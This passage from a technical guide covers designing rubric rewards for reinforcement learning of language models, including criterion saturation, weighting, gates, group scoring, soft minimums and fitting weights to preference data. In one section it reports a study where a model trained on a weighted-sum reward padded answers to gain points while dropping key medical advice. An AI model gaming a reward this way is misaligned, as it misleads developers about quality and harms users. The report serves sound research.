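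Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were saturated and 20–33% were unreached. Together these criteria held 45–51% of the weight within their categories.

The share of criteria that were contrastive varied little across low, medium and high weights, staying within 50–52% on the multimodal set and 55–59% on HealthBench. This fits the lack of correlation between weight and variance, for which the paper gives no coefficient.

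The combined figure hides a difference between the two datasets. About 31% of the multimodal criteria were unreached and 17–18% were saturated, while on HealthBench 17–21% were unreached and 24–26% were saturated. A developer who finds more unreached than saturated criteria should look for ones that the policy cannot yet meet or the judge cannot verify. More saturated than unreached criteria suggests that the rubric is becoming too easy.

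These shares also depend on how many rollouts are in a group, which the paper does not state for this measurement.

### Contrastive criteria with a negative push

A criterion can vary within a group and still lose out in the update. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, call a criterion *suppressed* if the rollouts that satisfy it have a negative total advantage. (They also count a total of exactly zero, if no more than half the group satisfies the criterion.) Their example has four rollouts and four criteria, with weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1:

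| Rollout | C1 (3) | C2 (3) | C3 (1) | C4 (1) | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.15 |

C3 has a pass rate of 50%, the best possible, but both rollouts that satisfy it have negative advantages, so the update makes them less probable. The saved verdicts are enough to detect this. In the notation of the earlier formulas, the total advantage of the rollouts that satisfy criterion $j$ is

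$$\sum_{i:\,b_{ij}=1} A_i = \frac{G}{W\sigma}\Big[w_j\,p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\text{cov}(b_j, b_k)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the criterion's own contribution, which is 0.25 for C3. The second term depends on which other criteria pass or fail along with it. C3 tends to pass where C1 fails, which contributes 3 × (−0.125) = −0.375 and more than cancels the 0.25.

When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, over 25% of the prompts had at least one suppressed criterion throughout training. Suppression can be appropriate when two criteria really compete, such as completeness and brevity, because the weights are supposed to decide between them. In a small group, the negative covariance may also be due to chance and reverse in the next group. A criterion deserves attention if its total covariance stays negative over many groups.

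### How often a useful criterion looks saturated

The table extends the earlier calculation for eight rollouts to larger groups. It gives the chance, $p^G$, that a contrastive criterion looks saturated in a group of $G$ rollouts.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% | under 1% |
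| 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

With 16 rollouts, a criterion with a true pass rate of 95% looks saturated about 44% of the time. Likewise, a criterion that the policy satisfies 5% of the time looks unreached in about 44% of groups. Even when all 16 rollouts pass, we can rule out only true pass rates below about 83% with 95% confidence.

Average variance is more reliable than the count of saturated criteria for comparing two rubrics or two starting models, particularly if their groups differ in size, because its bias is easy to correct. In groups of $G$ rollouts, the measured variance averages $(G-1)/G$ of its true value, which is about 6% too low for 16 rollouts. Multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ corrects this.

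Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the error on real scores in *RARE*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts, eight per request, and replaced criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks. They then drew smaller groups at random from the scores in 3,336 such revisions and counted how often a criterion looked saturated even though an omitted script had scored lower. The rate was 13.2% with four scripts and 4.73% with six. These figures underestimate the real error because they treat the result from eight scripts as the truth, and a group of eight also misses failures.

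The number of rollouts to sample depends on the purpose of the measurement. A forecast of how much signal a training step will contain should use the group size planned for training, even if a larger group would reveal more contrast. Eight rollouts are enough for criteria of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups contain both passes and failures when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%, a figure that corresponds to groups of eight. At a pass rate of 10% or 90%, the share falls to 57%.

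Deleting a criterion, or concluding that the policy can't meet it, requires more evidence. *sGPO* (2026) suggests $G = 1/p$ as the smallest group likely to contain a success, where $p$ is the success rate. For a criterion met 5% of the time, that means 20 rollouts, but the chance of seeing at least one success is then only 64%. Raising it to 95% takes about 60 rollouts, which would be wasteful for every prompt. A more efficient plan is to start with 16 rollouts per prompt, then sample another 48 only where the first 16 tied on a heavily weighted criterion, and judge the new ones only on the criteria in doubt.

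### How the picture changes during training

A measurement on the starting policy goes out of date as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* recorded the rewards of 32,653 groups while training Qwen3-8B with eight answers per prompt. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, read the whole rubric and gave each answer one score between 0 and 1.

| Around step | Groups with all rewards tied | Groups with every reward at least 0.8 | Mean standard deviation |
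|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.2% | 74.4% | 0.073 |
| 200 | 28.6% | 75.8% | 0.066 |
| 350 | 22.8% | 75.2% | 0.068 |
| 500 | 24.6% | 76.2% | 0.065 |
| 700 | 22.4% | 75.8% | 0.064 |

Overall, 24.5% of the groups tied. Every answer scored 0.8 or more in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in 2.2%. The share of ties did not grow during the run, but the spread of rewards shrank by about an eighth. The method kept rewriting its rubrics, which may have limited the ties. In a comparison run that updated its rubrics on a fixed schedule, the share of ties stayed at 27–32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. That run's figures come from 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The rise at the end is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

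This is consistent with the many unreached criteria that Tyagi and colleagues found. When no rollout in a group meets a criterion, the rollouts usually still differ on something else in the rubric, so the group seldom ties. Counting tied groups therefore misses most unreached criteria. A single overall score also cannot show which criteria the answers satisfied, and a weak judge may give the same high score to answers of different quality.

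Ties can also come from the answers. If the policy has started to write nearly identical answers every time, even a good rubric cannot separate them. To check for this, the method counts how many of the three-word sequences in a group are distinct and measures how far apart the answers' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) lie. It treats the rubric as the cause of the ties only if the answers differ on at least one of these measures.

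Tian and colleagues plotted the share of the initial criteria that all eight answers in a group had fully met at least once, and the curves rose more steeply late in training. A cumulative curve can only go up, and a single lucky group is enough to count a criterion permanently. The steeper rise is still informative because training used each prompt only twice, and criteria counted on the first pass could not be counted again on the second.

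They also tested whether saturated criteria stayed saturated. For each of 940 revisions from the first pass through the data, they sampled eight new scripts at the end of that pass and scored them on the criteria the revision had replaced. Every original group had fully satisfied these criteria, but only 56.0% of the new groups did. At the end of training the figure was 66.3%. Some of the failures may be real lapses, since the policy was no longer training on these criteria, but sampling error predicts the same drop. On the first test, 86.6% of individual scripts got full marks. If every script had independently had that chance, only 32% of groups would have been perfect, rather than 56.0%, so some criteria were evidently close to saturated and others were far from it.

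### Pooling results over steps

Training produces new verdicts all the time, and combining them reduces the sampling error at no extra cost. A simple way is to keep two running counts for each criterion, $a$ for passes and $b$ for failures, both starting at 1. After each new group, multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and add the new passes and failures. The estimated pass rate is $a/(a+b)$. If the counts are the parameters of a Beta distribution, the standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, the expected variance is

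$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}.$$

Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts satisfy a criterion on the first visit to a prompt and all 16 do on the second. The second group alone gives a pass rate of 100% and no variance. With $\rho = 0.5$, the pass and fail counts after both visits are 23.25 and 1.25, which give a pass rate of 95% and an expected variance of 0.047. The estimated pass rate can't reach 0% or 100%, and the expected variance can't reach 0, so a criterion isn't judged useless just because every rollout in one group satisfies it.

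*CERO* (2026) uses a forgetting factor in this way to predict the reward variance of each prompt's next group. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that older results bias the estimate towards the policy's past behaviour but make it much less noisy. Both papers apply the idea to a single pass/fail reward. Applying it to criteria is harder because many rubrics belong to a single prompt, and training may return to that prompt only once or twice. For these rubrics, extra rollouts from the current policy are more useful than old verdicts. If all prompts share a rubric, every step provides fresh evidence, and the developer can average the within-group variance across prompts.

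### Unreached, or impossible to verify

When no rollout in a large sample satisfies a criterion, the policy may be unable to meet it. The criterion's wording or the way the judge applies it may also prevent any answer from passing. To distinguish these cases, one can edit the best rollout until it plainly satisfies the criterion, then run the judge on it several times. If the judge still rejects it, more training will not help.

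If the judge accepts the edited answer, the next test is to add the criterion to the policy's prompt and sample again. If the policy now passes, it can meet the criterion but seldom does so unprompted. Xia and colleagues use this difference by showing the model the criteria its answers missed and training it to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing them. If the policy still fails, it probably needs example answers or an easier intermediate criterion.

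The judge's written reasons help find the fault. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that satisfied a criterion by explaining GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, failed the answer for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require. If the reasons for a dozen failures repeatedly include a requirement that is not in the rubric, the wording or the judge needs to change.

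Some criteria are faulty as written. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes ways to make a sound criterion faulty, which can also serve as a checklist for finding faults. One is to ask the judge to check correctness without specifying what to check against. "Names the correct diagnosis" in the headache rubric has this fault unless the rubric also states the diagnosis. Another is to require one exact phrase or format when many would be acceptable.

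Bundling several requirements into one verdict is harder to notice, because each requirement is reasonable on its own. One criterion in Tyagi and colleagues' multimodal dataset requires the answer to identify nine labelled objects in a star chart. If a policy reads each label correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all nine right in about 1% of its answers, and the criterion would look unreached in 85% of groups of 16 answers. Nine separate criteria, each with a ninth of the weight, would all be contrastive.

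Tian and colleagues leave criteria with uniformly low scores in the rubric because these may represent requirements the policy has yet to meet. Keeping such a criterion is sensible once an edited answer has passed it.

Saturated criteria need the opposite test, which is to delete the content a criterion checks for and judge the answer again. If a headache answer still passes the emergency criterion without the emergency symptoms, the criterion's perfect pass rate is no evidence that the policy gives emergency advice.

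## Setting weights and hard requirements by hand

Pass rates don't show which criteria matter, so a language model, the developer or the rubric's author has to decide. A hard requirement has a stronger effect than a weight because an answer that fails it can lose credit for everything else.

### Choosing the numbers

Equal weights are the simplest choice, and a reasonable one if nobody can justify weighting the criteria differently. If answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others too, most sets of weights rank the answers in nearly the same order. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts from HealthBench, with and without importance labels in the rubrics. On 1,000 held-out prompts, the model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them. They give no error range, so the gap is only weak evidence that labels do harm, but it doesn't support using them either.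 With only the essential criteria in the rubrics, the model scored lower, at 34.9%. *Not All Criteria Matter*, described earlier, by contrast found a large benefit from importance weights on general instructions.

*Importance tiers* require a coarser judgment than numeric weights do. The rubric writer puts each criterion into a class, and the developer chooses one weight per class. Gunjal and colleagues set Essential to 1.0, Important to 0.7, Optional to 0.3 and Pitfall, which covers common errors to avoid, to 0.9. The developer can then adjust four numbers instead of tens of thousands, but has to treat all essential criteria as equally important.

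HealthBench's physicians gave each criterion its own points, from −10 to 10, so the weights can reflect the particular conversation. An answer's score is the sum of its points, including negative points for faults, divided by the highest total it could have earned. Tyagi and colleagues convert the penalties into positive criteria, which shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group equally and so leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. This equivalence fails when rewards are clipped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a training reward that raises negative totals to zero, so a bad answer and a worse one can get the same reward.

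Language models can propose weights for far more prompts than physicians have time to review. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models draft a rubric for each question about an image, with weights of 1 (auxiliary), 2 (important) or 3 (key). Another model call merged the drafts and kept only the criteria that most of them supported.

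Gunjal and colleagues published an example of such weights for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the first correction is only partial, and a total of 8 for three lesser items. An answer that gets only the recommended dose wrong still earns 17 of the 22 positive points.

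The same rubric shows why the sign of each weight needs checking. Its pitfall criterion has a weight of −1 and describes a fault, beginning "Does not mention the risks". The tier weight of +0.9 is meant for criteria worded the opposite way, which a response satisfies by avoiding the error. Applying +0.9 to this criterion as written would reward a response for omitting the risks.

### A single score for the whole rubric

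A developer can also leave the weighing to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared *explicit aggregation*, which sums separate verdicts using the tier weights, with *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads all the criteria and their labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both cases. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Training with it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, compared with training on a 1–10 rating from a judge that saw no rubric.

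In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) repeated the comparison on medical prompts, with five training runs per method at each of three model sizes. The table gives mean HealthBench scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Weighted sum, best checkpoint | Single score, best checkpoint | Weighted sum, final step | Single score, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
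| 7B | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.160 |
| 14B | 0.232 | 0.242 | 0.039 | 0.143 |

Neither method consistently leads at the best checkpoint. The single score's advantage appears late in training at the two larger model sizes, where the weighted sum collapses. However, the final scores vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation for the single score at 14B is 0.117).

The single score doesn't show the verdict on each criterion, so a developer who trains on it should also score the criteria separately on a sample of rollouts. This requires only a modest amount of extra grading.

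*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of score by adding a rubric score to an overall rating from a judge that did not see the rubric. On RewardBench v2, which tests how well a reward ranks answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall rating alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7. A 7B model trained on the rubric alone scored 57.9 on a writing benchmark, compared with 53.2 when trained on the overall rating alone, even though the rubric had ranked answers less accurately.

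### How the number of criteria sets a category's weight

In a weighted sum, a category's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c$ is the set of criteria in the category. This share grows with every criterion that someone adds. Suppose a language model writes 20 criteria of equal weight, 12 on completeness, five on accuracy and three on safety. Completeness then has 60% of the weight and safety 15%, though nobody decided that completeness matters four times as much. Completeness criteria are easy to think of, so lists written without a limit tend to drift this way.

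Even with weighted tiers, an answer can fail an essential criterion and still score high. The medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released has 47,584 essential criteria, 52,748 important ones, 34,261 optional ones and 20,215 pitfalls. Multiplying these counts by the tier weights gives essential criteria 42% of the total weight, important ones 33%, pitfalls 16% and optional ones 9%. A rubric with the average number of criteria in each tier has a total weight of 5.6, so an answer that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others scores 0.82.

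*Category normalization*, which the category-balanced reward described earlier uses, separates the two decisions. It combines the category averages using shares $v_c$ that the developer chooses and that sum to 1:

$$r = \sum_c v_c\, \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}.$$

With equal shares in the 20-criterion example, each safety criterion rises from 5% to 11% of the reward, and each completeness criterion falls from 5% to 2.8%. Adding a thirteenth completeness criterion takes weight only from the other twelve.

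Weng and colleagues apply the same principle to whole components. Before averaging, they scale each component to between 0 and 1, so a rubric with 20 items counts no more than one with five. The components are the rubric score, the overall rating and the share of automatic checks passed (for length, required words and similar constraints). In their 7B training runs, the average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with the rubric alone, to 47.8 with the overall rating added, and to 49.9 with the checks as well.

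Normalization makes the reward more sensitive to judge errors in categories with few criteria. If safety had only one criterion, a third of the reward would depend on a single verdict, which could be wrong. Splitting a criterion into parts that share its original weight avoids the counting problem without this risk, but only if rubric writers apply the rule consistently.

### Checking hand-set weights

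*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes checks that need no training run. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential. If $n_i$ of them say yes, the criterion's *content validity ratio* is

$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2},$$

which runs from −1 for no votes to +1 for a unanimous yes. The first check is the rank correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the weights. A negative value means that, on the whole, the rubric gives more weight to what the panel considers less essential.

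The second check asks how much of its score an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion, where core means a ratio above zero. This *failure score retention* is

$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \min_{i \in \text{core}} \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The headache rubric from earlier has weights of 5 for the emergency symptoms (A), 3 for the user's other medicines (B), 3 for the correct diagnosis (C) and 1 for the diary (D). If A, B, C and D receive 5, 3, 5 and 1 votes from five experts, their ratios are +1, +0.2, +1 and −0.6. The rank correlation between these ratios and the weights is 0.83, so the weights order the criteria well. A, B and C are core, and the smallest core weight is 3 out of a total of 12. The retention is therefore 0.75, which means an answer with the wrong diagnosis can still score 75%.

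The researchers applied both checks to 60 rubrics written by human experts for office tasks and command-line tasks. In 12 of them the panel rated every criterion the same, so no correlation could be computed. In the other 48 the correlation averaged only 0.195, and it was negative in 10. Retention averaged 0.950 across all 60. GPT-5.5 played the panel, voting as five expert characters it had invented for each task, so some of the 10 negative correlations may reflect the panel's mistakes rather than the experts'. A low correlation is best treated as a reason to ask the rubric's author about particular criteria.

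High retention is partly due to the length of the rubric. With $n$ core criteria, the smallest can have at most $1/n$ of the weight, so retention is at least $1 - 1/n$. For a rubric with 20 core criteria, retention is at least 0.95 whatever the weights. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent a rubric in which failing any one core criterion should ruin an answer.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed essential

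*Compensation* occurs when an answer fails an essential criterion but recovers the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the headache prompt, and all four mention the emergency symptoms.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.92 | +1.27 |
| 4 | A | 0.42 | −1.50 |

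Answer 1 has the wrong diagnosis but covers other medicines and the diary. Answer 2 has the right diagnosis but covers neither. The update makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2 less probable.

A larger weight on C can fix this example. To outweigh all the optional criteria together, an essential criterion needs a weight greater than the sum of theirs, which is 4 here. In a rubric with four essential criteria and 26 optional ones of weight 1, each essential criterion would need a weight above 26, which is far larger than ordinary importance weights.

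*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the harm from compensation between criteria in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of roughly 20 to 30 criteria per prompt and evaluated it on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers grew to about four times their original length. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

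The experimenters found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them with the training reward. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, gain an extra term and still score higher than before.

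They then tripled the weights of critical criteria, which made up about one in seven of all criteria, and set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, no better than before. Halving the limit on answer length also made little difference, and appropriateness ended at 27.1.

The size of the loss depends on the evaluator. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, but by 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge.

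### Gates and vetoes

A *gate* withholds the whole reward until an answer meets the essential criteria. Yu and colleagues label every criterion as essential or additional and compute

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

The factor $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. $m_{\text{format}}$ is a *veto*, which is 0 if the answer gets stuck in repetition or mixes languages, whatever its content. A length bonus given only to correct answers is the same kind of gate.

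When criteria A and C are essential, headache answers 1 and 4 score 0, while answers 2 and 3 keep their scores of 0.67 and 0.92. The update now favours both answers that name the diagnosis.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three datasets. With their reward, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with a reward that only checked the final answer. It scored 73.5 before this training. Besides the gate, their method introduced detailed rubrics, automatic verification of some criteria and a rescaling of scores. They did not test the gate alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

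With a gate, one judging error on an essential criterion can reject a good answer. If the judge is right 95% of the time on each of three essential criteria, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all three passes only 86% of the time. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues require the model that writes the rubric to confirm that the trusted reference answer, when one exists, meets every essential criterion. This catches requirements that a correct answer would fail. They also have a model extract values such as numbers or option letters from the answer where it can, and check them with code. Their trained judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly and got every criterion right for 87.3% of answers.

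### Groups of criteria that must all hold

A gate treats all the essential criteria as one block. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead divides the whole rubric into two to five groups, which in clinical cases follow the stages of care: ruling out emergencies, working up the problem and deciding what happens next. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With $q_i = 1$ if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

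$$r = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k U_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i,$$

where $U_k$ is the total weight of group $k$ and $W$ that of the whole rubric, with negative weights counted by their size.

If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, a small improvement in one of them raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{U_k}{W} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

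In a weighted sum, the rate at which expected reward rises with a criterion's pass probability is always that criterion's share of the weight. In a group that is rewarded only when every criterion holds, the rate depends on how likely the others are to hold. For four criteria of equal weight, the rate is higher in the group than in the sum when the others each pass with probability $p$ above 63%, because $4p^3$ then exceeds 1. Below that it is lower, and at 30% it is about a ninth of the rate in the sum. Grouping removes the incentive to satisfy an easy criterion in isolation, but it also removes the incentive to take the first step towards a group the policy cannot yet complete.

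In the full method, called ProRubric, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. This clause can penalise faults that no original criterion mentions. Among the same edits to untrained answers, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

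The table gives the medical results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
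| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, so the way the reward combined the verdicts caused part of the damage. Strictness does not seem to explain the recovery, however, because partial credit and a single overall score did as well as all-or-nothing groups. In all three rewards, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward on its own. In science, the same grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

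None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as that model's. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by doing well on another. Each group's weight is also the sum of its criteria's weights, so any imbalance in the number of criteria per group remains.

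A missing criterion may matter as much as how the criteria are combined. The experimenters added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and gave it the weight of an average group. With the plain weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as from grouping. With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 43.1. The new criterion covers almost the same qualities as the physicians' test, so these gains partly reflect training on what the test measures. Still, a developer who finds compensation should check whether the rubric has a criterion against padding before changing the formula.

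### Soft minimums

Groups and gates require someone to decide which criteria belong together or are essential. A *soft minimum* needs no such labels. Montero and colleagues start from GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each criterion's scores within the group before averaging them. They replace the average with

$$A = -\frac{1}{k} \ln\!\left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k Z_j} \right),$$

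where $Z_j$ is the answer's standardised score on criterion $j$ and $M$ the number of criteria. As $k$ approaches 0 the result approaches the average, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest of the scores. For small $k$ it is roughly the average minus $k/2$ times the variance across criteria, so an uneven answer loses to a balanced one with the same average. Criterion $j$ receives a share $e^{-kZ_j}/\sum_\ell e^{-kZ_\ell}$ of the credit for small improvements. At $k = 2$, the missed diagnosis has 86% of that credit in headache answer 1.

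The next table compares the advantages of the four headache answers. The groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, and for simplicity all advantages are standardised over these four answers.

| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Gate on A and C | Groups | Soft minimum, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | +0.35 | −0.98 | −0.30 | +0.22 |
| 2 | A, C | −0.12 | +0.67 | +0.90 | −0.38 |
| 3 | A, B, C | +1.27 | +1.28 | +0.90 | +1.46 |
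| 4 | A | −1.50 | −0.98 | −1.51 | −1.30 |

The soft minimum still ranks answer 1, which has the wrong diagnosis, above answer 2, because it penalises unevenness and answer 2 fails two criteria while answer 1 fails only one. It does not account for the diagnosis mattering more than the diary, since standardising a pass/fail criterion removes any weight applied beforehand. Developers can apply weights after standardising instead, but in single runs at 7B this lowered the soft minimum's scores.

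On HealthBench, with five runs per method, the soft minimum helped mainly by preventing scores from collapsing late in training. At 14B, its best checkpoint averaged 0.254 and its final one 0.217, compared with 0.207 and 0.042 for GDPO's average and 0.243 and 0.157 for the hard minimum. At 7B, its best checkpoint scored about the same as the ordinary weighted sum's (0.214 and 0.213), but its final checkpoint scored 0.152, compared with 0.035. Montero and colleagues raised $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training, a schedule they selected on the same benchmark at 7B. The final score was sensitive to the starting value, falling from 0.204 to 0 in the single runs used for selection when $k$ started at 1 instead of 0.5.

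Any rule that gives extra weight to the lowest score also gives extra weight to judge errors. When Montero and colleagues completely randomised one criterion's verdicts, its influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the hard minimum and 1.2 times under the soft one. The noise did not detectably change the 3B model's HealthBench score, though random errors are less harmful than errors a policy can learn to exploit.

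### The cost of strictness

Requiring an answer to meet many criteria at once makes success rare. Suppose the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently, and writes eight answers per prompt.

| Criteria that must all hold | Chance that one answer succeeds | Chance that all eight answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% |

When all eight fail under an all-or-nothing reward, they tie at zero and the group gives no training signal, even though every criterion is contrastive on its own. In the ProRubric runs with a single group, 63–66% of the sampled groups had identical rewards, so the sampling and judging spent on them produced no reward signal. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was no worse.

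A gate has the same problem on prompts where the policy never meets an essential criterion. Yu and colleagues kept only training prompts on which at least one of eight initial answers got no credit for an essential criterion. This removes prompts where the gate would make no difference, but it keeps those where every answer fails. Their rescaling can help if the answers fall short on an essential criterion to different degrees, because it raises the best answer's score to 0.5, which can pass the gate, but no answer passes if they all score zero.

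A softer gate can avoid these ties by multiplying the reward of a failing answer by a factor $\lambda$ instead of by zero. To rule out compensation with pass/fail criteria, every failing answer must still score below every passing one. A passing answer earns at least the total essential weight $E$, and a failing one at most $W - w_{\min}$, where $W$ is the total weight and $w_{\min}$ the smallest essential weight. Hence

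$$\lambda < \frac{E}{W - w_{\min}}.$$

For the headache rubric, the limit is 8/9, so halving the reward of failing answers is enough. For a rubric with four essential and 26 optional criteria of equal weight, the limit is 4/29, or about 0.14.

With the softer gate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$ in any group where every answer fails, so the policy trains at full strength on whichever answer collected the most other points. This is useful if those points are steps towards the essential requirement, but otherwise it teaches padding. If the policy has never met a requirement, it is safer to add the hard gate only after other training has produced some rollouts that pass.

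## Fitting weights to preference data

If people have already chosen between pairs of answers, a developer can find the weights that best predict those choices instead of setting the weights by hand.

### From choices to weights

The judge first scores both answers of every pair on every criterion. For pair $i$ and criterion $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. With the preferred answer's lead $m_i = \sum_j w_j\, d_{ij}$ and its Bradley-Terry probability $P_i = 1/(1+e^{-m_i})$, the loss over all pairs and its gradient for one weight are

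$$L = \sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -\sum_i (1-P_i)\, d_{ij}.$$

Each step of the fit moves a weight against the gradient of the loss. A pair raises the weight of a criterion on which the preferred answer scored higher and lowers the weight of one on which it scored lower. The change is larger when the current weights gave the actual choice a low probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the fit is a logistic regression on score differences, so standard statistical software can do it.

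Suppose people have compared four pairs of answers to the headache prompt. All the answers mention the emergency symptoms, so criterion A doesn't affect the comparisons. Criteria B (other medicines), C (diagnosis) and D (diary) each start with a weight of 1.

| Pair | $d_B$ | $d_C$ | $d_D$ | Lead $m$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
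| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The gradient is −(0.50 + 0.50 − 0.27) = −0.73 for C, −0.04 for B and +0.23 for D. A step of size 0.5 raises C to 1.37, leaves B almost unchanged at 1.02 and lowers D to 0.88. The loss falls from 2.01 to 1.78.

With these four pairs, the weights would grow without limit as fitting continued, because weights of 20, 30 and 20 rank every pair correctly, as 2, 3 and 2 do, but with a smaller loss. A penalty on large weights stops this. GRPO divides out the overall size of the weights when the rubric is the whole reward, but the size matters if the rubric score is added to another reward.

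Fitting a weight for each criterion also requires criteria that recur across prompts. A criterion written for a single question about headaches appears in only a handful of pairs, which is too few to fit its own weight. For rubrics made of such criteria, a developer has to fit coarser weights, such as one per importance tier.

### Rule-Based Rewards

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used fitted weights to correct an existing reward model. That model had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, on data without unsafe requests. They added a linear model to it:

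$$R(y) = R_{\text{help}}(y) + \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(y).$$

Most of the features $\phi_j$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that the answer fits a description, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, to refuse briefly or to decline with empathy.

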